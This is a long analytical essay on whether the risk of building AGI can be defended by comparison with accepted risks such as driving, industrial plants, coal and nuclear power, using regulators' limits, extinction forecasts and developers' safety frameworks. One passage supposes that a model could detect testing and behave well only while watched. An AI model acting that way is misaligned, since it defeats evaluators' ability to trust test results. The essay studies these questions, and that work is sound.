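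Resistance grew with the number of deaths. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. The historian Peter Norton, who tells this story in *Fighting Traffic*, describes how the industry then worked to shift responsibility for safety from drivers to people on foot. It argued that the social benefits of cars justified rebuilding cities around them. The American Automobile Association led the teaching of road safety to schoolchildren. People who had been using the street came to be called "pedestrians", and those who crossed it in the wrong place "jaywalkers". By the 1930s, Americans broadly understood that the roadway was for cars.

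Other changes made driving easier to defend. More people bought cars, so more of the people put at risk by driving were drivers themselves. Britain required drivers to insure against injuring other people in 1930, and the United States introduced federal safety standards for vehicles in 1966. American road deaths peaked in the 1970s at more than 50,000 a year and then fell until the end of the century, even though people drove further every year.

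People accept the risk of driving today partly because of wider participation, compensation and lower risk, which are changes that a theorist like Hansson or Fletcher would welcome. They also accept it partly because of a decision to make pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way. Both changes had taken place by the time the public had grown used to road deaths and newspapers had stopped treating each one as news, and we cannot tell from today's tolerance how much each contributed.

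### Do people judge driving by a laxer standard?

In 2023 the psychologist Ian Walker and his colleagues Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis tested whether people in the United Kingdom make allowances for driving that they don't make for other things. They wrote pairs of statements that differed only in subject, and gave each person in a large representative sample either the motoring version or the other one. In one pair, described in Davis (2024), *Motonormativity*, 75 percent agreed that nobody should smoke in crowded places where others have to inhale the smoke. When the statement was about driving and car fumes instead, 17 percent agreed. Respondents were also far more likely to want the police to act when someone stole a car left in the street than when someone stole other belongings left there.

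Walker and colleagues called the bias "motonormativity", the unconscious assumption that travel by car is normal and its harms unavoidable. People who didn't rely on cars showed much the same pattern as regular drivers, so the bias does not seem to be simple self-interest. Politicians and doctors share it, according to *Motonormativity*, a news item from the European Transport Safety Council. If the people who set official limits on traffic risk share the bias, those limits are not independent evidence that the public's tolerance is reasonable.

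The contrast between smoke and exhaust is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. A smoker can easily step away from the crowd, but a city that stopped all driving in populated areas would have trouble supplying its shops. Someone who agrees with the statement about smoke and rejects the one about exhaust may be weighing these benefits. To show bias, the researchers need pairs of statements about activities with similar benefits, and the evidence from other pairs is mixed.

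In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) put five pairs of statements to 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, this time asking each person to rate both statements in a pair on a seven-point scale. The gap for fumes was again large, at 2.15 points, but for loud music against loud cars it was only 0.39. Respondents were slightly less inclined to hold drivers responsible for the harm they cause than to hold operators of dangerous machinery responsible, by 0.29 points. The other two pairs showed the opposite pattern, with respondents less fatalistic about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, and less willing to make non-drivers subsidise driving than to make non-cyclists subsidise cycling.

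The five pairs correlated only weakly with one another, and Walker and te Brömmelstroet concede that they chose the pairs somewhat arbitrarily and that a better set probably exists. Their samples were not representative of the three countries. The composite score was lower in the Netherlands than in the other two, which fits their theory that surroundings shape these judgements. The studies make a good case that people overlook some harms of driving, especially pollution, but they don't show that people excuse drivers in general. The difference was small on responsibility for injury, which is the matter closest to tort law.

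### Factories and their neighbours

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make insecticide, escaped from a tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the subsidiary that ran the factory. The gas drifted over crowded settlements where people were asleep. The state government of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates that include deaths in later years run to 15,000 or more. More than half a million people received compensation for injuries.

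A factory's neighbours cannot always protect themselves by moving away or pressing the authorities for stricter controls, although a defender of everyday risk would say they can. Many of the people nearest the Bhopal plant lived in informal settlements because they could afford nothing better. The local journalist Rajkumar Keswani had been warning in print since 1982 that the plant could destroy the city, yet on the night of the leak the tank's refrigeration system was off, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was either out of service or too small for the job.

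The neighbours did not get much in return either. The plant made insecticide for farmers across India and employed only a small share of the people it endangered. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. Edward Broughton's 2005 review of the disaster in *Environmental Health* put the average payment to families of the dead at $2,200. Payments this small do not meet the condition in the earlier premise, that a company may impose a one-sided risk if it stands ready to pay for the injuries.

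Bhopal was the worst industrial accident in history, so it would be unfair to judge every factory by it. In a 2015 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Currie, Davis, Greenstone and Walker studied the opening and closing of 1,600 American plants that emitted toxic pollutants. When a plant opened, houses within half a mile lost about 11 percent of their value, and low birthweight became about 3 percent more common among babies born within a mile. A homeowner who wants to leave must therefore sell at a loss, and the loss is largest for those with the most reason to go. People who move in later are compensated, in a sense, by a lower price, but the previous owner bears that loss rather than the factory.

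Local jobs are the benefit companies most often offer. Ash and Boyce (2018), in *Racial disparities in pollution exposure and employment at US industrial facilities*, matched federal records of toxic releases with records of who worked at each site. Black and Hispanic Americans generally bore a larger share of the pollution risk than of the jobs, and the gap was wider for better-paid jobs. Overall, plants that created more risk for the surrounding community did not employ more people.

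Hansson's case for factories depended on the neighbours of different plants using one another's products. Almost everybody does buy manufactured goods, but the exchange is fair only if the plants are spread around. A family that lives beside a chemical works suffers worse health, while people in cleaner districts buy the same goods at the same price. Most factories are much safer than the Bhopal plant was, but they still fall short of the equity that Hansson requires.

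### Coal and nuclear power

Coal plants kill people mainly through fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs over years. Nobody can identify the individual victims, because a death from coal looks like any other heart attack or stroke, so researchers estimate the number statistically. In *Electricity generation and health*, Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimate that air pollution causes about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal in Europe. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. A large one-gigawatt plant running 80 percent of the time produces about seven terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate it would cause around 170 deaths annually in normal operation.

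Our World in Data puts the corresponding figure for nuclear power at about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed might eventually die of radiation-induced cancer. Some researchers include people across Europe who received lower doses, and their estimates are several times higher. Even by those estimates, nuclear power would be far safer than coal per unit of electricity. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, and about 2,300 to the strain of the evacuation.

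Nuclear accidents can displace people as well as kill them. The authorities moved about 350,000 people away from the area around Chernobyl, and many never returned. A person could reasonably object more to a small chance of losing her town than to a larger chance of dying a little earlier from heart disease. Fischhoff's participants rated nuclear power as extreme on dread and on the number of people a single accident might kill. Both are features of the risk, whether or not the participants gave them the right weight.

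People's calm acceptance of coal is much harder to justify. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman and colleagues, 2023) attributed 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to particles from coal plants. There were more than 43,000 of these deaths a year until 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020, after operators had fitted equipment to remove sulphur from the exhaust, burned less coal and closed plants. The country could therefore have had electricity without most of those deaths. Yet an observer using Starr's method in 2005 would have concluded that American society found 43,000 deaths a year acceptable.

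People's uneven tolerance of the two power sources has also led to harmful policy. After Fukushima, Germany shut several of its reactors and replaced much of their output with fossil fuels. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A defender of AGI could fairly argue from this that a society that blocks a technology because of a frightening accident may end up with more deaths from the familiar technology it keeps. But this argument depends on knowing how dangerous both options are, which for reactors took decades of operation to establish.

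### How far each example has the four features

| Feature | Driving | Factories | Coal power | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Partly: fully among drivers, hardly at all towards pedestrians | Partly at best: neighbours share in an economy of factories but bear more than their share of the danger | Partly: users of the grid endanger one another, but those downwind suffer most | Partly: all users share the power, but only some live near a reactor |
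| Small per person | Partly: tiny on each trip, much higher over a year and in poor countries | Partly: usually small, but not in Bhopal | Partly: small for most people, with a very large total | Fully, on the record so far |
| Avoidable | Partly: a person can drive less but cannot stay off the street | Partly for owners who sell at a loss, not at all for those too poor to move | Not at all for most people, since particles travel hundreds of miles | Partly: people can live elsewhere, but accidents have displaced whole towns |
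| Repaid by broad benefits | Partly: non-drivers gain from deliveries and ambulances, drivers gain most | Partly: goods reach nearly everyone, good jobs reach few neighbours | Fully for people with electricity | Fully for people with electricity |

The case for accepting the risks of driving, factories and power plants is strongest on their broad benefits. It is weaker on mutuality, the feature that makes driving such an attractive precedent, because the risks are only ever partly mutual, and it is weakest on avoidability.

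A defender of AGI can use these gaps to argue that AGI needs to meet no higher standard than the one society applies now. If people may drive although pedestrians pose them no comparable danger, then a risk does not have to be fully mutual to be permissible. If people may run coal plants although nobody downwind can escape the smoke, a risk does not have to be avoidable either. Critics who insist that AGI meet all the conditions would be holding it to a standard that their own driving and electricity use do not meet.

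The inference is sound in ruling out any single feature as an absolute requirement. But it doesn't justify a risk that lacks all of them, because each example has something that offsets what it lacks. People who breathe a power plant's smoke also get electricity, and most people who face traffic also travel in it. The argument also depends on the premise that society is right to permit driving and coal power as it has practised them.

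Critics can reply that society was wrong to tolerate coal plants, because one-sided, inescapable risks need a special justification and coal plants imposed them for decades without one. What society tolerates now would then be a poor standard for judging new risks. History gives this argument some support. Cars took over American streets partly through a publicity campaign, and coal pollution killed tens of thousands of people a year, though plant operators later showed they could mostly prevent it.

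Taken to its limit, this second lesson would rule out nearly all traffic, which few critics would accept. But a person can accept driving and still object to much of the way people drive. Walker and te Brömmelstroet take roughly this position. They say that private motoring always harms others, however useful it is to the driver, and that society may therefore expect drivers to keep the harm as low as they can. The United Nations' target of halving road deaths and injuries by 2030 rests on a similar idea. On this view, driving would still be a precedent for building AGI, but it would support placing duties on developers as well as letting them proceed.

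Another difficulty with the defender's lesson is that society has no single standard for acceptable risk. Issues in Science and Technology observes that if passenger jets were anywhere near as deadly as cars, there would be no commercial airline industry. Nuclear regulators are stricter still. Someone who asks only that AGI meet the existing standard has to say whether they mean the one for cars or the one for reactors, and can't settle that by pointing to the risks people already accept.

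Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue for stricter limits on risk, though not because of existential risk from AI, which they regard as speculative. They object that AI companies have set their own limits on acceptable risk, particularly for military systems, and that these are weaker than the limits engineers had already established in nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They cite Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

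Defenders of AGI who rely on Starr's method would also have to show that society could survive its mistakes with AGI and correct them. Starr trusted the balance a society reaches between risk and benefit because the society had made errors and then corrected them. Cars got seat belts and coal plants got sulphur controls after a great many people had died, and survivors could demand these changes.

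## How large is the risk to each person?

Everyday risks are easier to defend when they are small for each person, but driving is not always a small risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. People who accept the risk of ordinary traffic would refuse. Driving is therefore a precedent for AGI only if the risk from AGI is no greater than the risk people normally face on the road. That risk is usually measured as individual risk, one person's chance of dying from a hazard in a year.

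### Road deaths and regulators' limits

According to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the average person's risk that year was about 1.4 in 10,000. *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (Adhiambo, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the Global Burden of Disease study of 1.34 million deaths in 2023, or nearly 1.7 in 10,000. At a rate between the two, 1.5 in 10,000 per year, a person's chance of dying on the road over 70 years is about 1 percent.

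The WHO's headline fall of 21 percent since 2011 is in the death rate per head, while the number of deaths fell by 9 percent, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. The risk also varies widely between countries. In Great Britain about 1,600 people a year die on the roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000, which is a sixth of the world average.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published limits on the same scale, starting with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and wrote that the evaluation should be based on public opinion. HSE responded with a scheme that divided risks into three regions, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to its 1992 document on nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*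 extended the scheme to other industries.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally treats a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE doesn't apply these limits to traffic, but the average road risk in Britain is below the limit for the public, while the world average is above it.

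The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a much lower level. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the agency to say how safe a reactor should be. Its 1986 policy has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
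- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first objective, 0.1 percent of that risk, comes to 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission wanted a level so low that people living near a reactor would have no special reason for concern, but it did not claim that any risk above that level would be significant. It used the objectives to judge its regulations, but not as the sole test for licensing a plant.

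| Risk or limit | Chance of death per person per year | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Road deaths, world average | 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| NRC's cancer objective | About 2 in a million | 0.002% |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 0.001% |
| NRC's accident objective | 5 in 10 million | 0.0005% |

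### AI estimates on the same scale

Forecasters usually give the chance of an AI catastrophe over a decade or a century. Extinction spares nobody, so the chance that it happens is also each person's chance of dying in it. If AI has a probability P of killing everyone within ten years, and the danger is the same every year, each person's risk per year is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/10).

A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 percent a year, some 70 times the risk of dying on the road. A 1 percent chance is about 0.1 percent a year, which is 7 times the road risk and equal to HSE's limit for workers. The chance of extinction would equal the road risk at about 0.15 percent per decade. To meet the NRC's accident objective, it would have to be below 1 in 200,000 per decade.

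Published estimates fall on both sides of the road risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a long tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is his personal judgement. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that a 30 percent chance within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position", though he doesn't adopt that view himself.

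| Source | Event and period | Stated chance | Average per year | Multiple of road risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% | 0.3 |
| AI specialists in the tournament, median | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% | 2.6 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, median | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% | 3.4 |
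| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% | Over 70 |
| Gowers's example | AI kills everyone within five years | 30% | 7% | About 460 |

The last two columns assume that the danger is spread evenly over time, which few forecasters believe. If it arises mainly after somebody builds AGI, an average up to 2100 overstates the risk now and understates the risk after that point. The researchers' 5 percent also includes outcomes in which people lose control of their future but stay alive, so it overstates the risk of death. Some estimates can't go on the scale. Häggström judges the current risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" but gives no period, and 10 percent over a decade is a much higher yearly risk than 10 percent over a century.

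A defender of AGI can fairly cite the superforecasters, whose median estimate is about a third of the road risk and half of HSE's limit for the public, but their record on AI is poor. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. An AI reached that level in July 2025. People who expect slow progress will naturally give a lower chance of extinction this century, although someone who misjudges the speed of AI could still be right that people will control it.

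### Why these numbers differ from road statistics

The road figure comes from counting deaths. The two global estimates differ by about 15 percent, and next year's total will be close to this year's. AI has never caused an extinction, but that is little evidence of how large the risk is. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. By that rule, it would take 20,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below the risk on the road.

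Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened if they have a good model of how it would happen. For a reactor, they work back from the accident to the failures that could cause it, such as a broken pump, and forward from each failure to its possible results. They can then calculate the chance of the accident by combining the failure rates of parts that have broken many times. According to the NRC, nobody had such a method for the main type of American reactor until 1975. Before then, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. Even in 1987, the agency's advisory committee warned of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk.

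Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They at least had equations for this process, and Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, though their report ended by calling for further work.

AI researchers have no accepted estimate of the risk to each person. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that no relevant historical data exist on loss of control over AI, and that a single AI risk may involve many interacting scenarios. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the literature on rare and novel catastrophes that estimates depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range.

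Testing the systems does not fill the gap either. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet once people use it. A model that detects a test might also behave well only during the test. To trust the results, the testers must already know that the model isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they set out to learn.

Experts still disagree about the risk after discussing it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were not examine each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

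### Should anyone act on such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard risks of this sort as speculative, and there is a reasonable case for leaving the estimates out of policy. A number with no record or model behind it may reflect the person giving it more than the world. It can also look more precise than it is. People can multiply "10 percent" by eight billion lives and compare the result with the 1.16 million people who die on the roads, as though both figures came from the same kind of evidence. HSE's limits work because an inspector can challenge an operator's calculation, but an inspector would have no way to check Hubinger's estimate.

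The argument for acting on the estimates is that people have to decide whether to build AGI even if they don't have good numbers. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the risk were zero, but the evidence doesn't support zero any better than it supports 10 percent.

A person can strongly doubt the pessimists and still estimate that AGI is as dangerous to her as driving. Suppose she thinks there is a 1.5 percent chance that the risk is 10 percent per decade, and that otherwise there is no risk. Her overall estimate is 0.015 × 10 percent, or 0.15 percent per decade, which equals the road risk. To conclude that AGI is safer for her than traffic, she has to be more than 98.5 percent confident that the pessimists are wrong.

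A sceptic can reply that this reasoning makes it too easy to raise an alarm. Anybody can claim a 10 percent chance of doom, and we need a reason to give that claim even a 1.5 percent chance of being right. That is fair, but many of the people worried about AI build or study it, and they give reasons that others can examine. The argument justifies investigating their estimates, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate.

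Gowers takes a similar position. In October 2026 he explained why he had joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Gowers is not an expert on AI risk and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high. He had long been more anxious about climate change, and he admits that he had avoided the subject of AI risk partly for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. He asks whether, if he came to believe the 30 percent figure, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

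Gowers also argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million). This is a good argument for research, because research costs little and the same calculation would still favour it if the reduction were a hundred times smaller. It is less useful for deciding whether to stop building AGI, because stopping would cost far more. Whether stopping was worthwhile would depend on the size of the risk, and Gowers says he is too uncertain about that to argue for any particular position.

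Häggström says developers should have to show convincingly before each release that the risk is small. Reactor operators already have to meet a similar requirement. But if nobody can reliably estimate the risk, the rule would in practice forbid the release of any system that might plausibly be dangerous. Häggström would probably accept that result, but a defender of AGI would object that it bans systems because nobody knows how dangerous they are.

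### The Faust parameter

Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk to accept. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, and says that each time he crosses a street, his risk of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than 1 in 10^30. He is less sure about a risk of one in a million, which is broadly acceptable on HSE's scale as a yearly risk for each person. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He still hesitates to forbid the product for that reason alone, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

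The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2 percent. He does not think a lower risk would justify halting AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

The comparison between a Faust parameter and everyday risk depends on the period the parameter covers. A 2 percent risk spread over ten years is about 13 times the road risk. Spread over a century, it is only about 1.3 times the road risk, though still twice HSE's limit for the public. A defender of the 2 percent figure could add that people already face about a 1 percent lifetime risk of dying on the road, so 2 percent is not outlandish for a single person. That comparison does not settle whether 2 percent is also reasonable for humanity as a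 whole.

Häggström objects to applying the parameter to each release. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, regarded 2 percent as acceptable for one model, he would presumably accept it for the next, and rival companies could do the same with theirs. If every release carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n. That chance is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35, so by the 35th release extinction is more likely than not. Häggström says that this would take "a few dozen releases", and the large companies together could reach that number quickly.

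Aaronson's 2 percent covers AI development as a whole, so the objection doesn't defeat his own position. But anyone who adopts a total has to divide it up. If 35 releases are to stay within 2 percent in total, each can carry a risk of at most about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem, and in 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of a safety objective.

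Multiplying the risks in this way may exaggerate the danger if all the models share one hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the flaw exists and that, if it does, the first release will kill everyone. Surviving that release would prove there was no flaw, so the other 34 would add no risk. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, and a flaw that was harmless in a weak system could be fatal in a strong one, so surviving past releases is only limited evidence that the next one is safe.

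Companies can also lose track of the total risk if they look only at what their own model adds. Ziosi and colleagues say developers judge this "marginal risk" against different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the baseline becomes more dangerous each year, every release can be judged acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found clauses on marginal risk in the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the version they reviewed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had built a similarly dangerous system without them, because Anthropic would be adding little risk.

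### Do developers state a maximum risk?

Sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI later scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the 12 expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

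Several companies had stated how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, but not how likely an outcome that bad could be before they found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and did not state how much risk of loss of control it would tolerate. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals, because its work on measuring that risk was still exploratory. None described a process for choosing how much risk to tolerate, and almost none mentioned consulting anyone outside the company.

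The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and the reviewers had to use their own judgement. The reviewers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, an outsider can't tell whether it is aiming for the risk level of a reactor, a road or Häggström's taxi.

The companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own, and adds safeguards or delays release if it can. Ziosi and colleagues, reviewing the field in April 2026, say that these thresholds are a proxy for risk but leave out much of what determines it, including who might misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. They contrast this with American aviation, where the regulator rather than the manufacturer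 sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. The probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Companies have some reason not to give a number. If nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of AI to within a factor of 100, nobody could verify a promise to keep it below 0.1 percent. Cohere, one of the 12 developers, excluded autonomous and self-replicating AI from its framework because it considered the research on their likelihood too immature. Raman and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by recommending "good, not perfect" thresholds with wide safety margins, which developers and governments should set together with other affected groups.

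Governments have not supplied a number either. Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) examined the main regulatory frameworks in the European Union, China and the United States and found that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure, and that engineers then estimate a system's failure rate by testing it on many slightly altered inputs. Their example is an automatic braking system, for which engineers can specify the operating conditions and recognise a failure. The method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it offers no way to estimate the chance that a general-purpose AI escapes human control.

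## Does it matter that everyone could die at once?

A 0.15 percent chance of human extinction over ten years would give each person about the same risk of death as the world's roads. The expected number of deaths is also about the same, because crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million in a decade, and 0.15 percent of 8.2 billion people is about 12 million. But the road deaths are almost certain to happen, whereas the extinction risk has a 99.85 percent chance of killing nobody and a 0.15 percent chance of killing everyone.

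Statisticians would say that the two risks differ in correlation. If each of 8.2 billion people had an independent 0.15 percent chance of dying, the death toll would have a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of

√(8.2 billion × 0.0015 × 0.9985) ≈ 3,500.

The toll would therefore almost certainly fall within 20,000 of the average. Road deaths are not fully independent, since a bus crash can kill dozens and a new speed limit affects every driver. But no crash kills more than a tiny fraction of humanity. With a risk of extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the standard deviation of the death toll is 8.2 billion × √(0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 317 million.

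### Attitudes to mass death

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call a person catastrophe-averse if she prefers, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose death toll varies less. She would choose the road deaths over the extinction risk. A catastrophe-neutral person would be indifferent, and a catastrophe-accepting person would choose the extinction risk.

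It can be reasonable to prefer that people share the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. He thought they should all board the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. The American president and vice president, by contrast, avoid flying together because a single crash could leave the country without either.

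People who want their children, institutions or work to outlast them have a reason not to expose all of humanity to the same risk. Schelling's reasoning about a family sharing a plane seems to favour extinction over scattered deaths, because extinction would leave nobody bereaved. But the family can leave the rest of the world out of their decision, because it will carry on if their plane crashes.

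Surveys do not show that the public generally dreads large accidents more than an equal number of separate deaths. When researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground, 67 percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20 percent thought the opposite. Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed had similar results. But the answers can depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would leave exactly 400 dead, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble, but only 28 percent did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved.

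Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and participants could assume that society would survive. The studies are therefore poor evidence about extinction, but they count against the claim that people always object more to deaths that happen together.

### How regulators limit large accidents

Industrial regulators have separate criteria for societal risk, which HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". They often use an F-N curve, a graph of how frequently accidents kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and object to any plant whose curve rises above it.

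HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based its criteria on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers judged it barely tolerable after improvements.

HSE gave only one point, but inspectors needed a limit for accidents of other sizes. In guidance that it has since withdrawn, HSE assumed that the point lay on a line with a slope of minus one on logarithmic scales. On such a line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The limit is

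F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year.

The last row of the table extends this line to roughly the whole human population.

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year |

A 0.15 percent chance of extinction per decade is about 1 in 6,700 a year, which is 120 million times the extended limit. This comparison is only illustrative, because HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The extension also multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million, far beyond anything HSE or the ministers considered.

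The limit's strictness also doesn't come from everyone dying at once. Deaths multiplied by frequency equal 0.01 a year in every row, or one expected death per century, so the line has a slope of minus one. According to Rheinberger and Treich, only a steeper slope expresses catastrophe aversion. The figure of 120 million is the ratio between the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year and the 0.01 deaths a year allowed at a single site. A line with the same slope drawn through the road figure would allow the extinction risk. The extended line shows that HSE holds a chemical works to a far stricter standard than society holds global traffic, which is unsurprising because traffic consists of more than a billion vehicles.

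HSE has also been cautious about giving large accidents extra weight. In the withdrawn guidance, it noted that research had questioned the practice, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. Its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. But HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Extinction is an obvious candidate, although HSE does not name it.

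The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar extrapolation during the debate over whether a new particle collider in the United States might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into strange matter. One group calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this bound "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) replied that the bound still allowed 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive, and that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He scaled up the British limit for nuclear waste, roughly a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, to all of humanity. This gave a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year, some thousand times stricter than the extended F-N line.

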